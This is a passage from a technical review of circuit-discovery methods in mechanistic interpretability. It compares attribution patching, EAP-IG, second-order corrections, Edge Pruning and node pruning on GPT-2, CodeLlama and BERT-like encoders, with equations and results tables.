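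*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to several published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the edges barely changed how well the circuit approximated the model.

Conversely, a circuit can work well without resembling the reference. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library that runs many circuit-finding methods in a common format. They ran six on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit. Three gradient methods related to EAP found 60 to 67% of the heads. CD-T, which tracks each component's contribution without using gradients, found none. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLPs, which the published circuit does not explain.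 Yet CD-T's circuit recovered 89% of the model's behaviour in a patching test and all of it in a test with zero ablation.

ACDC found only 13% of the heads in that comparison. Seth and colleagues attribute this to their set-up, which required every method to produce a circuit of the same size, whereas ACDC's threshold normally determines circuit size.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the three language tasks and found that EAP recovered the reference circuits better on two of them. Because ACDC had already beaten HISP and SP, they concluded that EAP outperforms all previous methods, but they did not run HISP themselves. HISP with the task metric would have been the most informative comparison, because it differs from EAP mainly in scoring components instead of edges.

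EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues actually patched each edge and compared the effects with the EAP scores. The scores explained only 27% of the variance and were about twice as large as the real effects. In the worst cases, the metric changed quickly at first as they moved an edge's signal towards its contrasting value, then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted far too large a change. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

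The signs of the scores were informative, unlike those of HISP's scores. On the indirect-object task, edges from Name Movers mostly had negative scores, since patching them lowers the logit difference, and edges from Negative Name Movers had positive ones. Scores for edges from Previous Token, Duplicate Token, Induction and S-Inhibition Heads clustered around zero. The method is therefore better at finding the heads that write the answer than at finding the earlier steps by which the model arrives at it.

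Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The first is attention saturation. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, changing its query slightly barely alters the weights, while replacing the query might redirect the attention entirely. The second is cancellation, where a component's positive and negative effects along different routes offset each other. Their improved method addresses both.

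Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with flat gradients using integrated gradients, the technique that Hao and colleagues had applied to attention links in BERT. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient in the edge score with an average over m blends of the two inputs:

s(u → v) = (u(x′) − u(x))ᵀ (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂(input of v) at blend k

Blend k is k/m of the way from the contrasting input to the original, and five blends were enough in practice. Because most of the gradients come from points where the output has already changed, the method also works with KL divergence. It found more faithful circuits than EAP did, although both sets overlapped heavily with circuits traced by hand. Hanna and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure faithfulness directly instead of inferring it from overlap. Their conclusion also applies to the recovery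 test.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, returned to second derivatives, which Le Cun and colleagues had used for pruning in 1990. Let δ be the difference between a component's two activations, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. The corrected estimate is

Δ ≈ ∇Fᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The first term is ordinary attribution patching. The second never requires the full matrix H, which would be enormous. One extra backward pass gives the product Hδ, and multiplying this by δ gives the number needed. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the two terms as a reliability score:

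R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇Fᵀδ|)

The plain estimate is probably good when R is small, but its error may be as large as the estimate itself when R is near 1. One can therefore score all components with little compute and correct only the doubtful ones.

To see how this works and where it fails, suppose the metric follows (1 − t)³ as we gradually replace an activation, with t going from 0 to 1. The metric falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. At t = 0, the slope is −3 and the second derivative is 6.

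| Method | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −3 | −3 |
| With second-order term | −3 + ½ × 6 | 0 |
| The same in two half-steps | (−1.5 + 0.75) + (−0.375 + 0.375) | −0.75 |
| The same in five steps | −1 + 1/25 | −0.96 |

R is 6/(2 × 3) = 1, which correctly indicates that the first estimate is unreliable. The single correction overshoots and gives an estimated effect of zero. If the replacement is split into K steps, with new derivatives taken at each, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

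Zhang and Wang tested this on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. They traced most of the error to how later layers respond to the change, rather than to the patched component's own non-linearity. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the component's own curvature made the estimates worse than no correction. The better estimates also improved the recovery of known heads on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks.

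The correction covers each component separately. It omits the terms for pairs of components, as Le Cun and colleagues did, because there are too many. So at best it reproduces the result of patching components one at a time, which still misses both heads of an OR gate.

### Circuit scores as guides to pruning

Seth and colleagues tested whether circuit scores work for pruning, the reverse of using head importance scores as circuit scores. They removed 30% of the structure of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, according to different rankings. One ranking used a Taylor score, which is closely related to the head importance score. They then measured accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

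| Ranking | Type | BoolQ accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | – | 75.5% | 11 |
| Taylor | pruning | 77.5% | 94 |
| IBCircuit (learned masks) | circuit | 74.4% | 156 |
| EAP-GP (a variant of EAP-IG) | circuit | 70.0% | 56 |
| EAP | circuit | 65.4% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | circuit | 43.1% | 36 |
| Random | control | 39.2% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | circuit | 37.9% | 1,407 |
| Weight size | pruning | 37.8% | 3,335 |
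| Wanda | pruning | 37.8% | 13,000 |

About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so the models at 38% did no better than always answering "no". EAP's 65% is only slightly better than always answering "yes". The other three rankings clearly preserved the ability to answer the questions, and the Taylor score was the best of them.

EAP-IG did badly here even though it was designed to improve on EAP. Across ten head rankings, the more faithful a ranking's circuits were in patching tests, the less accuracy the model tended to keep after pruning by that ranking (rank correlation −0.78). The correlation comes from one model, one task and one random seed. Seth and colleagues report that the direction of the relationship changes between tasks, so this result is not evidence that faithful circuits are generally bad guides to pruning.

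There is still good reason to expect the two goals to diverge, because pruning deletes a component's whole output, while most of these circuit scores estimate the effect of replacing that output with the component's output on a contrasting input. A component that does the same necessary work on both inputs therefore gets a low circuit score, even though deleting it can ruin the model. A related experiment on quantisation, which stores some weights with less precision, fits this explanation. Faithfulness under zero ablation predicted how much accuracy the model kept (rank correlation 0.73), whereas faithfulness under patching did not (0.23, not statistically significant).

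## Pruning connections instead of heads

A list of important heads, whether from a ranking or from learned gates, does not show how the heads are connected. ACDC searches for the connections by testing edges one at a time. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al.) instead learns a gate for every edge, much as Voita and colleagues learned one for every head.

### Counting the edges

GPT-2 small and BERT-base both have 12 layers of 12 heads. A head in layer l of either model can receive input from the token embedding and from the 12 heads and one MLP in each earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13(l − 1) sources. If we treat the head's query, key and value as separate inputs, each source has three edges to the head. An MLP also receives the outputs of the heads in its own layer, so it has 13l sources.

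| Edges | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Into the queries, keys and values of heads | 3 × 12 × Σ (1 + 13(l − 1)) = 36 × 870 | 31,320 |
| Into MLPs | Σ 13l = 13 × 78 | 1,014 |
| Into the final output | 1 + 12 × 13 | 157 |
| Inside heads, from query, key and value to the head's output | 3 × 144 | 432 |
| Total | | 32,923 |

This is the size of the graph that ACDC searched in GPT-2 small. Head pruning has only 144 on-off choices in the same model, and each one removes many edges. Removing one head in layer 7, for example, cuts 427 edges: 237 that lead into it, 187 that lead out and 3 inside it.

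Even this graph ignores token positions, so an edge is in the circuit at every position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every position, which raises the number of edges to about 590,000 for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and over 25 million for Llama-3-8B.

### The same heads, wired differently

Suppose that head A is in one layer and head B in the next, and that the model answers correctly if the output layer receives a total above 1.5. We can wire the two heads in two ways:

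- In series, A sends a 1 to B, and B turns it into a 2 for the output. The output layer ignores A.
- In parallel, A and B each find a clue in the input and each send a 1 to the output. B ignores A.

| What we set to zero | Total in series | Total in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Head A | 0 | 1 |
| Head B | 0 | 1 |
| The edge from A to B | 0 | 2 |
| The edge from A to the output | 2 | 1 |

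In both models, removing either head makes the answer wrong, so someone who prunes heads by accuracy would keep both A and B and could not tell the models apart. Removing the edge from A to B would reveal the difference, because only the series model then gives a wrong answer.

Separate edges for queries, keys and values distinguish inputs that can change where a head attends from inputs that can change what it copies. An edge from an S-Inhibition Head into a Name Mover's query is an example of the first kind, while edges into values are of the second.

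### How Edge Pruning works

Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the model's weights and train only the masks. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the intact model on the contrasting input and store each component's output, ỹⱼ.
2. Run the masked model on the original input. Store each component's output yⱼ in a list, instead of adding it to a running total.
3. Build the input of every component i from that list, using a separate mask zⱼᵢ for each earlier component j.
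4. Compare the final probabilities with those of the intact model on the original input, and adjust the masks by gradient descent.

The equation for the third step is

yᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ])

Here fᵢ is the computation of component i, and the sum runs over everything before it, starting with the token embedding. Each mask mixes the original and counterfactual signals as the adapted head importance score does, but for a single edge instead of a whole component.

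For example, suppose a component receives 3, 1 and 2 from three sources on the original input, and 3, −1 and 0 on the contrasting input. With all masks at 1, it receives a total of 6. Closing the third edge replaces the 2 with 0, which lowers the total to 4. Closing the first edge leaves the total at 6, because that signal is the same on both inputs. The search will therefore discard the first edge, even if the component could not work without the 3.

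The list in the second step is necessary because all later components in an ordinary transformer share one running total. With masks on edges, one component may receive the original output of head j while another receives the counterfactual output, so they can't share a total. Storing every output separately takes much more memory.

The masks follow the hard concrete distribution, as in the work of Voita and colleagues. Bhaskar and colleagues first tried edge masks alone, but had trouble removing enough edges. They then added a mask for each node and multiplied the two:

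effective mask of an edge = edge mask × mask of the node it comes from

When a node's mask reaches 0, all the edges leaving that node close together.

Voita and colleagues set a fixed price per head, which Li, Cotterell and Sachan found to be an awkward way of controlling how many heads survive. Edge Pruning sets a target instead. If s is the share of edges removed so far and t is the target share, the loss includes the term

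Lₛ = λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Training adjusts the masks to lower this term, but adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. If the target is 95% and only 90% of the edges have been removed, λ₁ increases by an amount proportional to the 0.05 gap, and removing edges lowers the term more at the next step. If too many edges are removed, λ₁ shrinks. In the GPT-2 experiments, the target rose steadily over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs usually ended slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set its final value above 100%.

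The full loss is the KL divergence from the intact model's output plus Lₛ. It doesn't use the correct answers, so training should in principle produce masks that reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

After training, each mask has to become 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues average all the masks to get the share to keep, then search for the cut-off that keeps this share. With masks of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the first two become 1 and the others 0. They then test the rounded circuit on sentences that they did not use to train the masks.

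### A method from model compression

Bhaskar and colleagues say that they based their masks on CoFi, a method for making BERT smaller. Xia, Zhong and Chen (2022), in *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*, introduced it, and Chen is also an author of the Edge Pruning paper. CoFi learns masks of five kinds, for whole attention layers, whole MLPs, single heads, single neurons inside MLPs, and single entries of the residual stream. A weight stays in the model only if every mask that covers it is open. For a weight in a head, that means

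attention-layer mask × head mask × residual-entry mask

Xia and colleagues had found that head masks alone rarely removed all 12 heads of a layer, although removing a whole layer saves the most time. The layer mask solved this by removing them together. The node mask in Edge Pruning does the same for edges, removing many at once that would otherwise have to be removed one by one. CoFi also uses the hard concrete masks and the self-adjusting penalty, and it trains the pruned model to match the original's output probabilities.

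Xia et al. say that they followed Michel et al. and Voita et al. for their head masks. The head pruning work of 2019 therefore has a documented influence on a method for finding circuits. The inventor of attribution patching, however, probably arrived at the head importance formula independently.

CoFi works well as compression. BERT-base has 85 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, and scored 84.8% on MNLI. A pruned version with 26 million scored 84.9% and ran 2.7 times as fast, and one with 4.4 million scored 80.6% and ran 12.1 times as fast. But CoFi trains the weights along with the masks and puts nothing in place of what it removes, so its results show how small a good MNLI model can be without showing which parts of the original BERT were responsible for its performance. Bhaskar and colleagues changed both choices, as well as the unit of pruning.

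### Results on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) on four tasks. Two used indirect-object sentences, one with a single template and the other with 30. The third was Greater-Than. The fourth was to complete sentences such as "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun for the name.

On the single-template sentences and the pronouns, the three methods found about equally faithful circuits when the circuits were large, and Edge Pruning did slightly better when they were small. On the other two tasks, Edge Pruning was clearly better. With 30 templates, an Edge Pruning circuit that left out 98.8% of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit that left out 96.8%. It needed roughly 400 edges instead of 1,050, or 2.65 times fewer. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the simpler tasks are easy enough for a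 method that evaluates each edge separately.

They also varied the number of training sentences. All three methods removed about 96.6% of the edges. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model (lower is better) and the running time in seconds.

| Method | 200 sentences | 400 sentences | 100,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 18,783 s | 0.88 in 40,759 s | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 in 21 s | 3.66 in 43 s | 3.78 in 12,260 s |
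| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 2,756 s | 0.22 in 2,931 s | 0.20 in 3,042 s |

If the full model were certain of one name, a circuit that gave each of the two names a probability of one half would have a divergence of 0.69. EAP did not improve with 500 times as much data, so its error here comes from the linear estimate rather than from noise in a small sample. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows with the amount of data because the number of training steps was fixed at 3,000. At 32 sentences per step, it processes 96,000 sentences in total, even if it has to repeat the same 200. The comparison leaves out EAP-IG, the version of EAP with averaged gradients, which Hanna and colleagues developed at about the same time.

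Edge Pruning recovered the circuits of both compiled models exactly. This is a useful check, but ACDC had already done the same, also with zero ablation. The list-reversing model needed some tuning. It was easy to make the pressure to remove edges too weak or too strong until Bhaskar and colleagues increased the number of training steps to 6,000.

Edge Pruning trains tens of thousands of masks, so it has far more freedom than a method with 144 gates and might assemble a circuit that the model does not use. In a test relevant to this risk, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each edge of a circuit twice, once from the circuit and once from the full model, and measured the damage. Every edge that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges mattered only to the circuit, perhaps because the full model had a backup that the circuit lacked. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore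 advise checking findings from a circuit on the full model. They did not report running Edge Pruning on a network with scrambled weights, the test in which Conmy and colleagues had shown that subnetwork probing found structure that was not there.

Across 12 random starts, the method found circuits of nearly the same size and faithfulness, but the edges it picked varied more. Two circuits for the same task typically shared 50 to 70% of their combined edges.

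### Two prompts in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues then used Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges and is about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit when they prompted the model with an instruction and another when they prompted it with three solved examples. They also tested the edges the two circuits shared.

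| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Shared edges only | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within 3 points of the full model on the kind of prompt used to find it. The edges they share make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, whereas two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share less than one edge on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

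The overlap supports this, but the differences between the circuits are harder to interpret. The two circuits share 35% of their combined edges. Repeated searches on the same task in GPT-2 small shared only 50 to 70%, so some of the difference here may come from the search rather than the prompts. Repeating the search with each kind of prompt would show how much. With solved examples, accuracy falls from 87.25% to 68.25% when only the shared edges remain, so at least some of the other 811 edges are needed for the higher accuracy.

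The circuit also gave a first hint of how the model does the task. One head attends from an operator, such as "and", to the token before it. A later head receives the first head's output and attends from the next operand back to the operator. Bhaskar and colleagues hypothesize that the two heads together work out the value of the expression, based on their attention patterns and the connection between them. They did not test this with interventions.

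A circuit search on GPT-2 small took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor, while each CodeLlama search took about 35 hours on 32 high-end processors. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that EAP is faster on small datasets, that their method can need more memory, and that circuits with hundreds of edges remain hard to interpret. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

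### Cheap filters before expensive searches

One way to reduce the running time is to discard most of the model with a fast method first. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) run EAP with a very low threshold to remove only the least promising edges. They then run Edge Pruning on what is left, using the EAP scores as starting values for the masks. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of the edges removed, this took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. The KL divergence was 0.188, compared with 0.190.

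When EAP removed 94% of the edges by itself, it lost some of the S-Inhibition Heads, which get low scores individually, while the hybrid kept all four. The order of the two methods matters because the second cannot restore an edge that the first discards. A pair of duplicates that both score zero, as in an OR gate, could therefore still disappear in the first stage. Gu and colleagues tested only one task on one small model and did not tune the threshold.

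Head pruning can also serve as the filter. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, started from an existing pruning method called FLAP, which scores heads by their weights and activations without retraining the model. They found that it often removed heads that matter only for a particular task. Their contrastive version multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between two activations:

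score = |W| × ‖X(original) − X(contrasting)‖

Conmy and colleagues had adapted the head importance score in the same way, so a head that does the same thing on both inputs scores near zero.

Andersen and colleagues compared the results with circuits from an automated form of path patching, the technique that Wang and colleagues had used by hand. At matched performance in GPT-2 small, ordinary FLAP kept 87% of the path-patching heads on average while removing 45% of all heads. The contrastive version kept 86% of the path-patching heads while removing 68% of all heads. On the pronoun task, it needed 38 heads, compared with 87 for ordinary FLAP, and those 38 included every head in the path-patching circuit.

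Andersen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pruning cannot replace circuit discovery, because the pruned models were still larger than the path-patching circuits and pruning ignores how heads combine. Their comparison favours path patching because it treats path-patching circuits as the truth. On the docstring task, the heads kept by the contrastive method even performed better than the path-patching circuit. Pruning was clearly useful as a first step, though. Running path patching only on heads that at least one of the two FLAP versions had kept shrank the search by 56% on average and cut computation by 60 to 93%. Both versions were needed because the contrastive score misses necessary heads that behave the same way on both inputs.

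### Returning to nodes

Edges between heads and MLPs don't show what happens inside a head or an MLP. Smaller units would help, but the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* therefore goes back to masking nodes, at several scales at once, from whole layers down to single neurons. This takes 55,465 masks in GPT-2 small, while a graph with that many nodes could have more than a billion edges.

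Like Edge Pruning, the method freezes the weights and replaces what it removes with counterfactual activations. The table compares the two methods. A head or MLP counts as removed from an Edge Pruning circuit only if no path through it remains.

| | Indirect object | Pronouns | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, Edge Pruning | 0.169 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
| KL divergence, node masks | 0.466 | 0.337 | 0.048 |
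| Accuracy, Edge Pruning | 95.2% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy, node masks | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Heads removed, Edge Pruning | 43% | 72% | 75% |
| Heads removed, node masks | 76% | 78% | 94% |
| MLPs removed, Edge Pruning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MLPs removed, node masks | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The node circuits have far fewer components and are about as accurate, but they match the model's probabilities less closely on all three tasks, probably in part because of the training objective. Besides the KL divergence, it rewards a circuit for scoring the correct answer above the wrong one by a set margin, so the masks can improve on the model instead of copying it. Edge Pruning's objective doesn't favor disconnecting an MLP completely if a few of its edges are useful.

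The node search took 350 seconds and 6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33 gigabytes for Edge Pruning. Edge Pruning's time is identical to the one Bhaskar and colleagues had published, so the two methods may not have run on the same hardware. The lower memory use is easier to explain, because node masks don't require a separate list of earlier outputs for every component. The paper acknowledges that its circuits don't show which nodes exchange information, so in the earlier example the search would return A and B for both models.

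Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) take a different approach in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. Their method, DiscoGP, learns masks for both edges and individual weights. They point out that masks on weights can remove part of a component but leave its connections in place, while masks on heads remove all of a head's connections or none. DiscoGP also trains the rest of the model to fail at the task once the circuit is removed, so that no duplicate of the circuit remains.

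Unlike Bhaskar and colleagues, Yu and colleagues replace what they remove with zeros. They argue that counterfactual activations still carry information about the original input, and report that circuits found by patching drop to near-random accuracy when everything else is set to zero. This is a fair objection to the claim that such a circuit can do the task alone. But a search with counterfactual activations can leave out computation that is the same on both inputs without affecting the output, so zeroing the rest tests the circuit on something it was not meant to explain.

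### Errors that circuits do not reproduce

If a circuit is the mechanism behind a model's answers, it should reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. The paper measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for the sentences the model got right and those it got wrong.

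| Circuit | Size | Model right, mean ablation | Model wrong, mean ablation | Model right, counterfactual | Model wrong, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traced by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

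Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that does not reproduce one of GPT-2's errors gives the correct answer. With counterfactual ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits therefore "corrected" about 82% of GPT-2's mistakes, even though they were trained to match its output. EAP-IG reproduced the most errors, but its circuit had about 25 times as many edges, so the table does not show which method is better at a given size.

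Part of the reason is that errors were rare in the data used to find the circuits. They made up only 135 of the 13,000 sentences, so a search could ignore them with little effect on its score. Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC on this task with half of the total weight on errors. The share of errors reproduced under mean ablation rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on the other sentences fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity is not the whole explanation, though. Another model, Gemma-2 2B, got 38% of a set of science questions wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of its edges still reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

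The model's errors might also be answers it chose by a narrow margin, which any small disturbance would change. To check, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had given by a similar margin. With counterfactual ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits agreed with GPT-2 on 84.3% of the correct answers in these pairs and 17.3% of the errors. On the science questions, however, matching the margins removed much of the gap in agreement in several cases. On the docstring task, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors at least as well as correct answers.

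Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-traced circuit lacked. They added 63 rules, each restoring one head at one token position. On new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Adding random rules of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, so the improvement did not come from making the circuit err more often in general.

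Many of the recovered errors could be traced to the object of the sentence. In "Courtney gave a bone to", for example, information about "bone" alters the signal that the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Movers' queries. Passing on just this altered signal made the original circuit reproduce 120 of the 137 recovered errors. When the researchers replaced the information about the object with that for "snack", the extended circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137. The object therefore helps to determine which name GPT-2 outputs, although the original account of the circuit gives it no role. Finding this required both adding heads to the circuit and testing a particular connection.

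### Five designs compared

Edge Pruning differs from the first pruning experiments on BERT in several ways, but earlier work had introduced most of the changes separately. Cao, Sanh and Rush had trained masks over frozen weights, and ACDC had removed edges by replacing the activations they carry with counterfactual ones. Unlike ACDC, Edge Pruning adjusts all the edges together as it searches.

| Method | Unit removed | Weights | Replacement | Objective | Output |
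|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | Head | Frozen | Zeros | Low loss on the correct answers, estimated from gradients | A ranking of heads |
| Voita and colleagues | Head | Trained further | Zeros | Low translation loss, plus a price per head | A smaller translation model |
| Cao and colleagues | Group of weights, by default one column of a matrix | Frozen, apart from a new output layer | Zeros | Correct labels, plus a price per mask | A subnetwork that does a language task |
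| ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues | Edge | Frozen | Counterfactual activations | Low KL divergence from the intact model, tested one edge at a time | A graph of connections |
| Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues | Edge | Frozen | Counterfactual activations | Low KL divergence from the intact model, with a target share of edges to remove | A graph of connections |

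## Edge circuits in BERT-like encoders

Researchers developed ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning on GPT-style models. BERT-base's components form much the same graph as GPT-2 small's, but the methods need some changes to run on BERT. BERT normalises its residual stream at a different point, its tokens attend in both directions, and a fine-tuned classifier outputs a few class scores instead of a next-token prediction.

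### What an edge carries

Edge Pruning builds each component's input as a plain sum of earlier outputs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) makes the condition for this explicit, describing the residual stream as a sum in a "pre-layernorm" transformer. There, each component normalises its own copy of the running total and leaves the total itself alone. GPT-2 works this way, whereas BERT follows the older design of Vaswani and colleagues and normalises the total after every addition:

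GPT-2: x ← x + f(normalise(x))

BERT: x ← normalise(x + f(x))

RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pre-training, keeps BERT's order. ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign, uses GPT-2's order, so the edge equations apply to it directly.

To see the problem in BERT, suppose the running total is (3, 0), head A adds (0, 4), and normalising scales a vector to length 1. (The real step also subtracts the average and applies learned weights.) Later components then receive (0.6, 0.8). If we cut only the edge from A to component B, it is unclear what B should receive. Subtracting A's share from the normalised vector leaves (0.6, 0), but normalising the total without A's output gives (1, 0).

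Either answer can serve as the definition of an edge. To get (0.6, 0), we freeze the scaling factors at their values from the original run. Each normalisation is then a fixed linear map plus a constant, so the input to component i is again a sum:

inputᵢ = Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ yⱼ + constant

Here yⱼ is the output of an earlier component j, and Tⱼᵢ combines all the normalisations between j and i. There are 22 normalisations between a head in layer 1 and the heads in layer 12. Edge masks work on this sum much as they do in GPT-2. Edge attribution patching has to apply Tⱼᵢ to the change in yⱼ before multiplying by the gradient at the input of i, or it will give many edges the wrong weight. However, freezing hides any effect that works through rescaling, including part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured in other models.

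We get (1, 0) by recomputing the normalisations without A's output. This includes the rescaling, but closing one edge now changes the strength of every other signal B receives. Each receiving component also needs its own chain of normalisations, which makes the search slower.

Head pruning avoids the problem because a head's mask acts on the sum within its own layer, before the normalisation.

### Attention in both directions

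If two sentences first differ at the eighth token, GPT-2's activations at the first seven positions are identical, and swapping them between the sentences changes nothing. In BERT, a single attention layer can spread the effect of a changed word to every position, so a circuit search cannot rule out any positions in advance.

The number of edges between whole components stays the same, because information still moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It grows if each token position has its own nodes. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* defines edges between positions for models in which a head at position t can attend only to positions 1 to t. With 20 tokens, that allows 210 pairs of positions per head, compared with 400 in BERT. In the last layer, the classifier uses only the final vector of the [CLS] token at the front, so heads in that layer affect its output only through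 what they add at that position.

In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, protein encoders that learned to fill in hidden amino acids much as BERT learned to fill in hidden words. The task was to restore an amino acid in one of two copies of a repeated segment. For the contrasting input, the researchers replaced every amino acid in the other copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute, then scored heads and MLPs with a version of EAP-IG for nodes. In ESM-3, about 14% of the components were enough to keep 85% of the performance on identical repeats, and about 17% were enough on repeats with mutations.

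Repeated searches consistently selected 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 heads. Of these, 99 attend mainly to positions a fixed distance away, and 43 favour particular amino acids. The remaining seven are induction heads, which attend from one copy of a repeated sequence to the matching position in the other. In GPT-2, an induction head can attend only to an earlier copy, but in ESM-3 it can also attend to a later one.

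### A score and a contrast for MNLI

For a classifier, the difference between two class scores can replace the logit difference between two names. On MNLI, this could be the entailment score minus the contradiction score. The contrasting input should change the label with the smallest possible edit and keep the same number of tokens, so that the positions in the two inputs line up. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), edge attribution patching requires an aligned counterpart for each prompt. Such pairs are easy to generate from a template but hard to find for ordinary MNLI sentences.

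Here is an invented example with three useful contrasts (A to C) and a poor one (D):

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The shop was open all weekend. | The shop was open on Sunday. | Entailment |
| A | The shop was **closed** all weekend. | The shop was open on Sunday. | Contradiction |
| B | The shop was open all weekend. | The shop was **closed** on Sunday. | Contradiction |
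| C | The shop was **closed** all weekend. | The shop was **closed** on Sunday. | Entailment |
| D | The shop was open all weekend. | **The senator wrote a long book about trains.** | Neutral |

Suppose we run BERT on the original but replace one head's output with its output on A, B or C. If the head matters and carries only one kind of information, the pattern of results tells us which kind:

| What the head carries | Output from A | Output from B | Output from C |
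|---|---|---|---|
| The word in the premise | Answer changes | No change | Answer changes |
| The word in the hypothesis | No change | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Whether the two agree | Answer changes | Answer changes | No change |

C has the same label as the original, but it is still useful because it separates heads that compare the sentences from heads that pass on a word. However, it doesn't distinguish heads that compare meanings from heads that only detect repeated words. Changing C's premise to "The shop was shut all weekend" would help to tell them apart, since the label is still entailment but the key word no longer repeats.

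D changes the topic, the grammar and the overlap between the sentences at once, so almost any head that carries content could appear important. Its label is also neutral, and the difference between the entailment and contradiction scores may not reflect a change to neutral. Another possible contrast, "The shop was not open on Sunday", adds a token, which moves the later words to new positions. Negations are also especially common in MNLI's contradictions, so a search might find heads that detect "not" and ignore the premise.

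*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the metric or the method of corrupting the input could lead to quite different conclusions about which components of the same model matter.

### Circuits of heads in fine-tuned BERT

Few researchers have looked for circuits in BERT-like text encoders, and the main studies select heads or trace links between them without searching the full graph of edges.

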